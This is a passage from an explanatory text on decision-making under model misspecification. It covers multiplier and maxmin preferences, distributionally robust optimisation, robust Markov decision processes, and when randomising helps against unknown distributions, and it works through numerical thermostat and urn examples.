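The order of the two minimums doesn't matter, so this equals the lowest multiplier value, −λ log E_q[e^(−u/λ)], over the models q in Q. For the thermostat with its two models and λ = 5, low heat is worth 3.8 and high heat 5.7, compared with 4.8 and 5.9 under plain maxmin.

Maxmin is the special case in which λ is infinite, so the unstructured models no longer affect the choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such an agent *misspecification neutral*. It may know that its models are wrong, but it acts as if one of them were right. They define an agent as neutral if it ranks f at least as high as g whenever every structured model gives f at least the expected utility of g. They prove that, within their framework, an agent meets this condition only if it uses maxmin. With a single model on the list, maxmin is the same as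 expected utility, so a maxmin agent takes the bet at 8 against 5. An agent with λ = 5 refuses the bet, even though it has the higher expected utility under that model.

Certainty-independence is the axiom that has to be dropped. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that any agent in their framework that satisfies it must use maxmin over its structured models. They replace it with weak certainty-independence, under which adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the agent's ranking, but scaling the stakes may. For example, suppose the stakes are divided by ten, so that the bet pays 1 or −1 and the alternative is a sure 0.5. At λ = 5 the smaller bet is worth 0.76, so the agent accepts it, although it refused the larger one. This seems reasonable for someone who doubts a model, since a wrong probability does little harm when the stakes are small.

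Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the agent two rankings, an idea they take from *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. The first is incomplete and places f above g only if f has the higher multiplier value under every structured model. The second governs what the agent does, so it has to be complete. An axiom they call caution connects the two by requiring the agent to choose a sure option over an uncertain one unless the first ranking places the uncertain one at least as high. Because of caution, the agent judges each option by its lowest multiplier value over the models. Without it, the agent could weight the models and average their multiplier values, a form that Giacomo Lanzani has used to study learning. It makes no sense to read a weight as the probability that a model is correct if none of them is, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues read it as the agent's belief that the model is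 the best approximation on the list.

An agent that follows the relative-entropy version still makes some use of its models. If every model assigns one event at least as high a probability as another, the agent will bet on that event at least as willingly, whatever the value of λ.

### States with zero probability

Relative entropy is infinite if p gives any probability to a state that q rules out. The multiplier rule therefore guards against wrong probabilities for the states q includes, but not against states q rules out.

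Suppose the thermostat's designer has the single model with a 0.6 chance of a cold night. High heat is worth at least 5 in both listed states, so its multiplier value is at least 5 at every λ. Low heat's multiplier value never exceeds its expected utility of 4.8. The thermostat therefore selects high heat however little the designer trusts the model. Now suppose the designer adds the state "cold with the window open" with a probability of 0.01, leaving 0.59 for cold nights with the window shut. High heat still has a much higher expected utility, 6.68 against 4.79. But once λ falls below about 1.5, the thermostat switches to low heat, which is better in this flat. At λ = 1, the open window, with its utility of −4, has over 99% of the weight in the worst case for high heat.

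The designer can get some of this protection without anticipating open windows. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, let the agent's decision change the probabilities of the outcomes it cares about. The designer could list indoor temperatures instead of kinds of weather, and model how likely each temperature is under each heater setting. A night with the window open then counts as a night when the room stayed very cold despite a high setting. A model with realistic tails gives such a night a small probability, which tilting can raise. So choosing what counts as a state matters at least as much as choosing λ.

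Hansen and Sargent also warn that a penalty on the weights given to the models guards only against weighting them badly. If the models put the chance of a cold night at 0.3 and 0.6, no reweighting gives a chance above 0.6. To guard against errors in the models themselves, the penalty has to apply to the probabilities that each model gives to outcomes.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Engineers and operations researchers more often set a limit on distance than a price. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey methods that look for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, which this literature calls an ambiguity set. In the notation used here, the agent maximises

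min over p in P of E_p[u(a)],

where P might contain every distribution whose relative entropy from q is at most η. This is the maxmin rule again, applied to a whole region around the nominal model.

The limit η and the penalty weight λ can be matched so that they lead to the same worst case. For the bet, η = 0.073 allows the chance of a loss to rise to 0.23, as λ = 20 does. With the limit there is no penalty to add back, so the agent values the bet at 5.36 and narrowly prefers it to the sure 5. But the match holds only for this bet. If the stakes are a tenth as large, the same limit corresponds to λ = 2. An agent with a fixed limit therefore ranks the small bet as it ranks the large one, as certainty-independence requires, while an agent with a fixed penalty weight need not.

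The shape of the region matters too. Kuhn and colleagues trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newspaper seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Quite different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined this way includes some very implausible ones. Later work mostly uses all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, usually the distribution of past observations. That distance can shrink as data accumulate, so the agent ends up optimising against the true distribution if the data come from it.

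*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives relative-entropy and Wasserstein sets as examples of one general definition, but they guard against different errors. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Take a Wasserstein radius of 1 around the model of the bet, measuring distance in units of utility. Three ways to use up this allowance are:

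- to lower both outcomes by 1, so that the bet pays 9 or −11;
- to move 5% of the probability from 10 to −10, a distance of 20;
- to move 1% of the probability from 10 to −90, a distance of 100.

Each change lowers the expected utility from 8 to 7, the lowest this set allows. A relative-entropy set permits only the change from 10 to −10, because the model gives −11 and −90 no probability. Wasserstein sets therefore protect better against outcomes that nobody has yet observed, but they still need a scale for measuring distance. A set built on outdoor temperatures would include nights colder than any on record, but it would not account for an open window, because opening a window does not change the outdoor temperature.

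### Pessimism

It can seem irrational to accept 5 instead of 8 because of a distribution one does not believe. Nobody who believes the model thinks the bet has an 86% chance of losing, and the environment is not adversarial.

Defenders answer that the worst case is used to test a decision and need not be a forecast. Orlando, in *When Models Are Wrong*, quotes Cerreia-Vioglio comparing the unstructured models to a safety belt. The agent also adds the penalty back to the bet's worst-case expected utility of −7.17, so it values the bet at 0.75.

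The answer is only partly satisfying. Refusing the bet gives up 3 on average if the model is right, and the sure 5 is the better choice only if the true chance of a loss is above 0.25, more than two and a half times the model's estimate. An error that size would be large for a careful model fitted to long records, but ordinary for a rough guess. The objection therefore applies to using a low λ with a good model, and much less to the rule itself.

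Some pessimism also has a statistical justification. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the agent's estimates of their values contain random errors. The action with the highest estimate will usually be one that the agent has overrated. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, and Kuhn and colleagues describe it as a weakness of methods that treat a fitted distribution as if it were correct. They also note that some popular regularisers, the penalties that keep machine-learning models from fitting their data too closely, are equivalent to worst-case rules, which helps explain why they work so well. This supports lowering value estimates modestly to allow for uncertainty, especially for actions whose values are hard to estimate.

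Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, as in Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn examples, but this is weak evidence for maxmin because it doesn't show that they choose well. Someone who finds maxmin too pessimistic can switch to minimax regret, which compares each action with the best one available under the same model, or drop the caution axiom and average over models.

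### The size of λ

The bet is worth 6.83 or 0.75 depending on a number that the agent seems free to choose. Its value also depends on the form of the penalty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also treat a version that replaces relative entropy with a squared measure of distance, for which the value is often the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. At λ = 5, the bet is then worth 8 − 36/10 = 4.4.

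Strzalecki suggests measuring λ from behaviour, by comparing what a person would pay for a bet with known odds and for a similar bet with unknown odds. The larger the gap, the lower the person's λ. This helps predict what the person will do, but it doesn't determine which λ a designer ought to give a thermostat.

Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use *detection error probabilities* to decide how much caution is plausible, guarding only against distributions that the available data could not easily rule out. For a given λ, a hypothetical statistician has to decide whether the data came from the worst-case distribution or the nominal model, and picks whichever makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is the average of the chance of picking wrongly when the nominal model is true and the chance of picking wrongly when the worst-case distribution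 is true. It is one half when the data cannot separate the two distributions, and close to zero when the data separate them easily.

Suppose the agent has records of 20 earlier bets of the same kind. At λ = 20, the statistician has to tell the nominal model's 10% chance of loss from the worst case's 23%, and picks the worst case if four or more of the bets lost. This rule is wrong 13% of the time if the nominal model is true and 28% of the time if the worst case is true, an average of 21%. At λ = 5, where the worst case is an 86% chance of loss, the average error rate is below one in 50,000, so 20 records are enough to dismiss that worst case.

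Suppose the agent guards only against distributions for which the error rate is at least 10%. At λ = 9.9, where it would switch to the sure 5, the error rate is about 3%, so it has to use a higher λ and takes the bet. With only five records, the error rate at λ = 9.9 is about 16%, so the 10% threshold allows a lower λ, and the agent refuses the bet. The threshold is still a choice, but it is easier to judge than a value of λ, and it makes the agent more cautious when it has less data.

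The method also shows why a λ chosen for one model should not be reused in another. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an economics lecture, applies it to the question of why American shares have paid so much more than safe bonds. Standard theory could explain the gap only if investors had a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50, and the economist Robert Lucas objected that nobody finds such high values in people's insurance or portfolios. The lecture follows a 2009 paper by Barillas and colleagues, which interprets the coefficient as doubt about the model of economic growth. With 235 quarters of data, a detection error rate of 10% is equivalent to a coefficient of about 34 if shocks to consumption are permanent, and about 168 if consumption returns to a steady trend. The second case needs a λ only a fifth as large for the same amount of doubt. By the lecture's formula, a coefficient of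 50 in the first case corresponds to an error rate of about 3%, so doubt can replace extreme risk aversion there only if investors worry about a model that the data would usually rule out.

Hansen and Miao find a similar problem as time steps get shorter. A wrong prior has less effect on the next step's utility, but the entropy penalty for changing the prior doesn't shrink. With a fixed λ, the agent's caution about its prior therefore disappears. They suggest shrinking λ in proportion to the step length.

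Detection errors measure only which alternatives fit past data, and better statistics cannot remove this limit. If the tenant first opens the window next winter, last winter's records contain no trace of it, however many nights they cover.

### Changes of mind

A worst-case agent may abandon its own plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a thermostat with two models, A and B, plans in the morning for the evening. Under both models, its sensor is equally likely to read damp or dry. On a dry evening it has no choice, and the result is worth 0 under A and 10 under B. On a damp evening, high heat is worth 8 under A and 2 under B, and low heat is worth 4 under both.

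In the morning, planning high heat for damp evenings is worth (0 + 8)/2 = 4 under A and (10 + 2)/2 = 6 under B, so its worst case is 4. Planning low heat is worth 2 under A and 7 under B, so its worst case is 2. The maxmin rule therefore selects high heat. In the evening the sensor reads damp. High heat now has a worst case of 2, while low heat is certain to be worth 4, so the rule selects low heat. The choice reverses even though the reading gave no information about which model is right. In the morning, A gave the worst case because of dry evenings, which no longer matter after a damp reading. An expected utility agent that updates its probabilities in the standard way never reverses itself like this.

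One reply is to commit to the plan. In the investment example of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the investor makes all choices at the start, which they say is to avoid the issue. A designer can easily commit a thermostat to the morning's plan by storing it, but commitment is harder for a government that faces new elections.

Another option is to work backwards, as Strzalecki (2013) does with a recursive formula in which the agent values each period by its present utility plus a cautious valuation of the next period. The thermostat first chooses low heat for a damp evening, then plans the morning around that choice. It never reverses its plan, but it is more pessimistic in the morning, when it values the high-heat plan at only (0 + 2)/2 = 1. This value combines model A on dry evenings with model B on damp ones, a mixture the designer never proposed.

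The multiplier rule with a single nominal model does better here. Its value depends on the average of e^(−u/λ), which is the same whether taken in stages or all at once. If u is the total utility at the end and λ stays fixed, the agent's choice in the evening matches its plan from the morning.

The difficulty returns when the agent discounts the future, because later utilities count for less while the penalty does not shrink, so the agent's caution fades with time. *Robust estimation and control under commitment* describes a remedy that discounts the penalty too, so the caution persists. But an agent that cannot observe part of the state then ends up with beliefs about the hidden part that are inconsistent from one date to the next. Recursive versions also affect when an agent wants information. Strzalecki's earlier paper shows that, among agents with variational preferences that stay the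 same over time, all except those using maxmin prefer to learn the outcome of a gamble sooner, even if they can do nothing with the information.

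## When a coin flip hedges against an unknown distribution

The proof that randomising never helps applies only to an agent with a single probability distribution. An agent that follows the maxmin rule has several, and it can sometimes gain from flipping a coin. The usual illustration comes from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn and a colour, and wins a prize if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red in the second urn can account for this. The chances of drawing red and black from that urn add up to one, so at least one colour has a chance of one half or more, and a bet on that colour is at least as good as a bet on the first urn.

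The maxmin rule accounts for the preference for betting on the first urn. Suppose the agent thinks that the chance of red in the second urn lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the prize has a utility of 1. A bet on either colour then has a worst-case expected utility of 0.4 with the second urn and 0.5 with the first.

Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin makes the second urn as good as the first. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, build an experiment on his argument. The person tosses a fair coin, bets on red if it lands heads and bets on black if it lands tails. If the chance of red is r, the chance of winning is

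½r + ½(1 − r) = ½.

The unknown r cancels out, so the bet is worth 0.5 whatever the urn holds.

The thermostat can randomise in the same way. Its designer cannot tell whether the chance of a cold night is 0.3 or 0.6, and the best fixed setting, high heat, guarantees an expected utility of 5.9. If the device instead selects high heat with probability h, its expected utility is 6.9 − h under the first model and 4.8 + 2h under the second. The two are equal at h = 0.7, where both are 6.2, so randomising raises the guaranteed expected utility by 0.3. This works because the two settings do worst under different models, high heat when cold nights are rare and low heat when they are common.

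The guarantee covers only the models on the list and mixtures of them. In the flat with the open window, where low heat is worth 4.5 and high heat 3.2, the randomising thermostat gets about 3.6, far below the guaranteed 6.2.

### The order of moves

Raiffa's calculation uses the same r for heads and for tails. Someone more pessimistic might take the worst case separately for each result of the toss. The agent holds a bet on red after heads and a bet on black after tails, and each is worth 0.4 at worst. The average is then also 0.4, which is no better than betting without the coin.

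The *order of moves* is whether the environment's worst case is fixed before or after the coin lands. For a randomised choice δ and a set of models Q, the two values are

- worst case first: min over q in Q of Σₐ δ(a) E_q[u(a)];
- coin first: Σₐ δ(a) min over q in Q of E_q[u(a)].

The first expression uses one model for all actions, while the second uses the worst model for each action, so the second can never be larger. The second is also a weighted average of the actions' maxmin values, so the earlier proof that randomising never helps applies to it. With h = 0.7, the thermostat's value is 6.2 if the worst case is chosen before the coin is flipped and 5.57 if it is chosen afterwards. High heat every night gives 5.9, so this coin flip helps only in the first case.

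A real urn is filled before the coin is tossed, and the toss has no influence on what is inside. Over many plays, half the bets win whether the toss comes before or after the draw, as long as the two are independent. So 0.5 is the right figure for an agent that decides in advance to follow the coin. But once the coin has landed heads, the agent holds an ordinary bet on red with a worst case of 0.4, and under the maxmin rule it prefers something else. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that such an agent would want to toss again, possibly without end. The maxmin thermostat changed its choice in the same way after a damp sensor reading. Commitment solves the problem here too, and a device that draws a random number and acts on it has made that commitment.

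The 0.5 is an average over the two results of the coin flip. If the urn is 40% red, the agent wins 40% of its bets after heads and 60% after tails. Someone who plays once gets one of these chances and never learns which. The coin replaces an unknown chance with a known average, but it doesn't change what is in the urn.

The pessimistic figure is the right one when something can react to the result of the coin toss. If the person running the game sees the toss and can then swap the urn, the bet is worth 0.4. Likewise, a tenant who opens the window because the heating has come on reacts after the thermostat has made its random choice, so randomising that choice doesn't protect against the tenant's reaction.

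### The minimax theorem and two kinds of adversary

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player has a finite number of options and may randomise, it makes no difference which of them announces a randomising scheme first. For the thermostat, the designer can announce h = 0.7 and be sure of at least 6.2. If an imagined opponent goes first instead, and can announce any chance of a cold night between 0.3 and 0.6, the opponent does best to announce 0.4. Both settings are then worth 6.2, so the designer gets 6.2 again.

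By the theorem, the designer loses nothing by announcing the scheme. The value falls when the result of the toss is revealed before the opponent chooses.

The calculation also shows that h = 0.7 is a best choice for an expected utility agent that believes the chance of a cold night is 0.4, although that agent is indifferent between all mixtures. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a general result based on Wald's work. If an agent can randomise and stick to the outcome, any choice it makes that fits the usual models of ambiguity aversion also fits expected utility. On this view, the preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's example depends on the agent being unable to randomise or unwilling to stick to the outcome.

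Yao's principle, a relative of the minimax theorem used in computer science, limits how much randomising can help. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) states it for losses. For any probability distribution over inputs, every randomised algorithm has some input on which its expected loss is at least as large as the average loss of the best deterministic algorithm under that distribution. Since no thermostat setting is worth more than 6.2 when the chance of a cold night is 0.4, no randomising thermostat can guarantee more than 6.2.

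Von Oswald and colleagues use the term *oblivious adversary* for one that knows the algorithm completely but can neither control nor predict its random choices. Suppose a computer is given 20 items, has room to store only five, and must later recall one of the 20. If it always keeps the first five, an adversary can ask for the sixth and the computer will fail every time. If it keeps five at random, it has a one in four chance of success whichever item an oblivious adversary asks for. An adversary that can see which items the computer kept can ask for one of the others, which reduces the chance to zero.

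An *adaptive adversary* sees the algorithm's earlier choices before it picks the next input. Online algorithms must answer each request before the next one arrives, and they are usually measured by the ratio of their cost to the cost of the best possible answers in hindsight. In 1994, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that if an adaptive adversary may also wait until the end to work out those best answers, any ratio that a randomised algorithm guarantees against it is also guaranteed by some deterministic algorithm. The adversary in Yudkowsky's objection to the weighted majority algorithm knows even more, because it has a copy of the random string and can see the algorithm's random choices in advance.

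Most natural variation is oblivious, meaning that it does not depend on the algorithm's random choices, just as frost does not depend on the random numbers a thermostat draws. A burglar who watches a guard choose random routes is adaptive, because he can respond that same night to the turns he has seen. But he still cannot predict the guard's next turns if the guard makes a fresh coin toss at each one.

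### Agents who disagree about the coin

In *ex post* randomisation, the coin toss comes after the state of the world has settled, so the agent has an even chance of winning whichever ball was drawn. The axiom that makes Gilboa and Schmeidler's agents favour mixtures concerns this case. In *ex ante* randomisation, the toss comes first and leaves the agent with an ambiguous bet, and the models treat this case differently.

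In a 2015 model by Kota Saito, the agent has a subjective belief that randomising will remove the effect of the uncertainty. In the urn example, the coin is worth 0.5 if that belief is 1, 0.45 if it is one half, and 0.4 if it is 0.

In a model Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang published in 2020, the environment first selects a scenario, which is a set of possible distributions. The agent then tosses a coin and acts on the result, and the environment selects the worst distribution within the scenario. Suppose the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.5 in one scenario and between 0.5 and 0.6 in the other. In the first scenario, betting on red is worth 0.4 at worst and betting on black 0.5, so tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 0.45. The coin is also worth 0.45 in the second scenario, whereas always betting on the same colour is worth only 0.4 in the worse scenario for that colour. The coin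 protects against the environment's choice of scenario before the toss, but not its choice of distribution afterwards. A designer might use this model for a flat where the climate is fixed but the tenant can react.

An agent can even dislike randomising. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, give the example of someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing. A bet on the temperature in Athens requires thinking about one unfamiliar city. A lottery between an Athens bet and a Beijing bet requires thinking about both, and still leaves the person with an ambiguous bet. In their model, the agent chooses how much to think, which takes effort but can narrow its set of distributions.

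In the urn example, suppose the agent can pay 0.03 to narrow the range for red to either 0.4–0.5 or 0.5–0.6, and can choose which. Akita and Nakamura offer optimism as one interpretation of such a choice. If the agent bets on red, it adopts the higher range and values the bet at 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47. If it tosses a coin before the draw to pick the colour, it has to settle on one range for both colours before the toss, so the best it can do is (0.5 + 0.4)/2 − 0.03 = 0.42. It would therefore rather pick a colour outright. If the toss comes after the draw, the agent doesn't need to narrow the range and values the gamble at 0.5.

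These models describe how different people might feel about a coin flip, but they can't be used to determine which value is correct. For that, a designer has to find out what in the environment can still change after the coin lands, and whether that change can depend on the result.

### Do people use the coin?

Kuzmics and colleagues tested Raiffa's argument on 364 people, who each made one choice. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red. The other held 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. Participants could bet on white, green or yellow. Some had a fourth option, a bet on green or yellow decided by a fair coin. A third party would toss the coin after the draw, and the experimenters would implement the bet it selected, so nobody could back out.

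White wins 49% of the time and the coin 50%, so nobody who understands the options and wants to win should choose white when the coin is available. Without the coin, an ambiguity-averse person may reasonably choose white, although an expected utility maximiser may not.

Some participants also watched short videos that contained no new facts about the prizes. The first went through the possible balls and explained that betting by coin flip wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. The second went through the possible tosses and explained that the chance of winning is unknown after heads and unknown after tails. Both videos described the same gamble, but with the moves in opposite orders. Participants without the coin option saw versions about an imaginary coin.

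| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| First (ball, then coin) | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Second (coin, then ball) | not run | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Only about a quarter of people took the coin unprompted. Two thirds took it after the first video and 41% after the second, so people's opinion of the coin depended a good deal on the order in which the gamble was described to them. Among those who saw both videos, 58% chose white without the coin option and 23% with it.

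Kuzmics and colleagues take this as evidence that ambiguity aversion is a considered preference. People who had heard both sides moved towards white where that choice is consistent with ambiguity aversion and away from it where it isn't. On this reading, up to 35% of people would like a coin and someone to enforce its result. The evidence is suggestive at best. Each group had only 44 to 60 people, and the researchers thought of the comparison between 58% and 23% after seeing the data. Choosing white over the coin also lowers the chance of winning by just one percentage point, so participants had little incentive to think hard. Of the participants without the coin option, 17% reported that the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% of those who had it.

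The 23% who still chose white fit none of the models above. The toss came after the draw, and even agents who dislike early randomisation should accept a toss at that point.

### All-or-nothing choices

Suppose the rules of the urn let a person split the stake. Betting half on red and half on black wins half the prize for certain, so the person doesn't need a coin. An agent doesn't need one either when its set of decisions and its loss are both *convex*. The set is convex if it contains every blend of its members, and the loss is convex if, in every state, a blend's loss is no larger than the average loss of its parts. The blend then does at least as well as the coin toss under every distribution.

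Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, asked in general when a random decision beats every deterministic one. They consider agents that minimise a *risk measure*, a number that summarises how bad an uncertain loss is. If the agent knows the distribution, some deterministic decision is optimal under either of two conditions:

- the risk measure and the set of allowed decisions are both convex;
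- the risk measure is *mixture-quasiconcave*, which means that a random mixture of two losses never has a lower risk than both of them.

Expected loss meets the second condition, in line with the old proof. Delage and colleagues show that some popular measures, which combine the average loss with its typical deviation from that average, fail the condition and can be lower for a coin flip than for either option, even when the probabilities are known. One such measure is the average loss plus half the mean absolute deviation. Option A has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 10, so its average loss is 1, its deviation is 1.8 and its risk is 1.9. Option B has a 90% chance of losing 2 and a 10% chance of gaining 18, so its average loss is 0, its deviation is 3.6 and its risk is 1.8. A fair coin flip between them has an average loss of 0.5, a deviation of 2.3 and a risk of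 1.65, which is lower than the risk of either option.

Tossing the coin didn't improve any outcome. It moved the average from which the measure counts deviations closer to the typical outcomes of both options, so the apparent benefit looks more like an artefact of the measure than an advantage of randomising.

The result is much broader if the agent does not know the distribution. For any ambiguity-averse risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, Delage and colleagues can construct a problem in which some random decision is strictly better than every deterministic one. In the working-paper version of *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, the set of allowed decisions in this problem is not convex, as happens when some quantities have to be whole numbers. For example, a company that can build one warehouse, in the north or in the south, cannot split it between the two places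 the way an investor can divide money between two funds.

The theorem implies that, for any reasonable way of being cautious about ambiguity, randomising helps in at least one problem, though not necessarily in most.

### Repeated decisions and linked errors

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the agent chooses an action, which, together with the current state, determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent knows only that these transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and it looks for the policy with the best worst-case total reward. Researchers again describe this as a game against nature, which picks the probabilities from the set.

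*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions and one unknown probability x between 0.1 and 0.9. Action a is worth 100 − 50x and action b is worth 50 + 50x. If nature sees the action before it picks x, it picks 0.9 against a and 0.1 against b, and the agent gets 55 whichever action it takes. If nature has to pick x without seeing the action, the agent can choose between them with a fair coin flip and get 75 on average, whatever x is. An agent that always chose a would still get 55, because nature knows the agent's policy.

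The coin flip helps here because both actions depend on the same x. Suppose a depends on x, but b depends on a separate unknown y with the same range. Then x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 can occur together, in which case every mixture is worth 55. An uncertainty set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the probabilities for each state-action pair can vary separately from those for all other pairs. It is *s-rectangular* if the probabilities can vary separately between states but may be linked across actions in the same state.

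Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why a deterministic policy is always good enough under (s,a)-rectangular sets. Let π(a) be the probability of action a and v(a) its value under the probabilities that nature picks for it. Since nature can minimise each v(a) separately,

min Σₐ π(a) v(a) = Σₐ π(a) min v(a).

The right-hand side is the coin-first value from the urn, so the action with the best worst case does at least as well as any mixture. This step fails under s-rectangular sets. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that in some cases every optimal policy randomises.

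So the shape of the uncertainty set already assumes an order of moves. Grand-Clément makes this explicit for environments whose probabilities may change at every step. If nature picks the probabilities after seeing both the state and the action, the problem is equivalent to one with an (s,a)-rectangular set. If nature sees only the state, the problem is equivalent to one with an s-rectangular set. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) similarly compares (s,a)-rectangular sets to games where players take turns, and s-rectangular sets to games where they move at the same time.

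Engineers often use (s,a)-rectangular sets because they are easy to compute with. They then assume, perhaps without meaning to, that the model's error can take its worst value separately for each action. For the thermostat, this would mean cold nights are common whenever it selects low heat and rare whenever it selects high heat. Its guaranteed value would drop from 6.2 to 5.9, and randomising would no longer help. Ho and colleagues report that s-rectangular sets are less pessimistic and typically lead to better policies, for instance when the set comes from data.

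How complicated the best policy has to be depends on the set. The results below, which Suilen and colleagues compile from earlier work, hold when nature picks the probabilities once and for all:

| Uncertainty set | Convex | Not convex |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Deterministic, same rule at every step | Deterministic, same rule at every step |
| s-rectangular | Randomised, same rule at every step | Randomised, uses the past |
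| Neither | Randomised, uses the past | Randomised, uses the past |

Grand-Clément proves that, with a convex s-rectangular set, the agent never has to mix more than d + 1 actions in a state, where d is the number of independent directions in which that state's probabilities can vary. With one unknown number, two actions are enough. The best probabilities can be irrational, as in an example with two states and two actions where the best probability is √3 − 1, about 0.73. Grand-Clément also warns that randomised policies can be hard to explain to the people who use them. A doctor, for example, may not want to tell patients that a random number generator chose between two treatments.

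### Fixed errors and changing errors

An agent that acts many times can also learn, and learning competes with the coin. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always leads to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each reward arrives one step after the choice, the next choice comes one step later, and the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. The worst-case totals are:

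| Policy | Worst-case total |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 |
| A fair coin every time | 2.37 |
| A fixed first action, then whichever action pays | 3.84 |
| A fair coin the first time, then whichever action pays | 4.29 |

A deterministic agent that learns does much better than one that only flips a coin. Flipping the coin adds 0.45 at the start, before the agent has any evidence, and is unnecessary after that.

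This changes if nature can switch the two actions before every choice. Past rewards then carry no information about the next one, so the agent can do no better than flip a fair coin every time, which has a value of 2.37. The same is true if nature has to stay constant but can make each action give a reward half the time. Allowing this makes the uncertainty set convex. The table of policies has a simpler entry for convex s-rectangular sets because nature can choose a mixture from which the agent can learn nothing useful.

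In a game called the Big Match, an opponent picks left or right each day. On days when the player waits, the player earns 1 if the opponent picked right and nothing if the opponent picked left. The player may also stop the game, once, and then earns 1 every day for ever if the opponent picked left that day, or nothing for ever if the opponent picked right. Suppose the opponent picks left with some fixed but unknown probability y. Grand-Clément and Vieille observe that the player then needs only one fair coin toss, to decide whether to stop on the first day or wait for ever. Stopping earns y per day on average and waiting earns 1 − y, so the plan earns one half on average for any y. An opponent that can change its behaviour defeats this plan and every other plan that a machine with finitely many internal states could follow, at least when the player cares enough about the distant future.

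Partial information makes these assumptions matter more. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) study robust processes in which the agent receives only a signal of the state. In their example, a dented blade makes a delivery drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind makes it drift with a probability that keeps changing. They call the first case full stickiness, because nature's choice is fixed from the start, and the second zero stickiness. In between, some choices become fixed along the way.

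When the agent sees the state and the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, the constant and changing cases have the same value, so a designer can ignore the distinction. Bovy and colleagues prove that with partial information the two cases can have different values and different best policies. Whether the agent or nature moves first within a step also changes the result, sometimes by a lot. They classify earlier algorithms for such problems and find that these rest on different, often unstated, assumptions about the uncertainty. Two correct programs given the same drone and the same range of drift could therefore return different best routes.

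For problems of finite length, Bovy and colleagues also show that the agent and nature have strategies that are best replies to each other. This extends the logic of the minimax theorem to agents that see only part of the state, provided the problem specifies who moves when.

### Networks that learn to randomise

In all these examples, a person worked out when to randomise. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether a neural network would learn to do this through training alone. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and gave each network random numbers along with its ordinary input. The network could ignore the random numbers.

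Training normally minimises the average loss over inputs. By the old proof, a network has nothing to gain on that measure from using the randomness. The researchers therefore changed the objective to

( average over inputs of (average loss over random strings)^q )^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the inputs with the highest expected loss count for more, and in the limit only the worst input matters.

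Because of the inner average, the objective penalises an input for being hard across many random strings, so the worst-case input is chosen before the coin is flipped. With only one string per input, training would penalise each combination of input and string separately, and randomness would again not help the network. The experiments needed several strings per input, and about ten in one task.

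The first task was the memory problem described earlier, with 20 items and too little room for them all. Networks trained on the average loss did not use the random numbers and always failed on some inputs. The networks began to randomise fairly suddenly when q reached about 16, and at q = 32 the network had some chance of success on every input. The second task was to colour ten points on a ring with three colours so that no neighbours matched. Each point could exchange information only with its neighbours and had too few rounds to coordinate. The randomised networks had a clear advantage once q was above 3. In the third task, an agent searched a grid for hidden treasure. An agent trained for bad cases took different routes with different random numbers and went straight to the treasure on a second visit, while one trained on the average always took the same route.

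On the first two tasks, von Oswald and colleagues also ran the randomised network many times and took a majority vote, which gave nearly perfect results even on hard inputs. Comparing this vote with a single deterministic run slightly favours the randomised network. Each run of the memory task reads the list again and can store different items, so twenty runs together have far more memory than one. A deterministic system allowed to read the list several times could also store a different part each time.

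The tasks are small, and training takes several times as much computation because every input needs several random strings. The protection also works only against oblivious adversaries.

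## Random assignment as protection against unlisted causes

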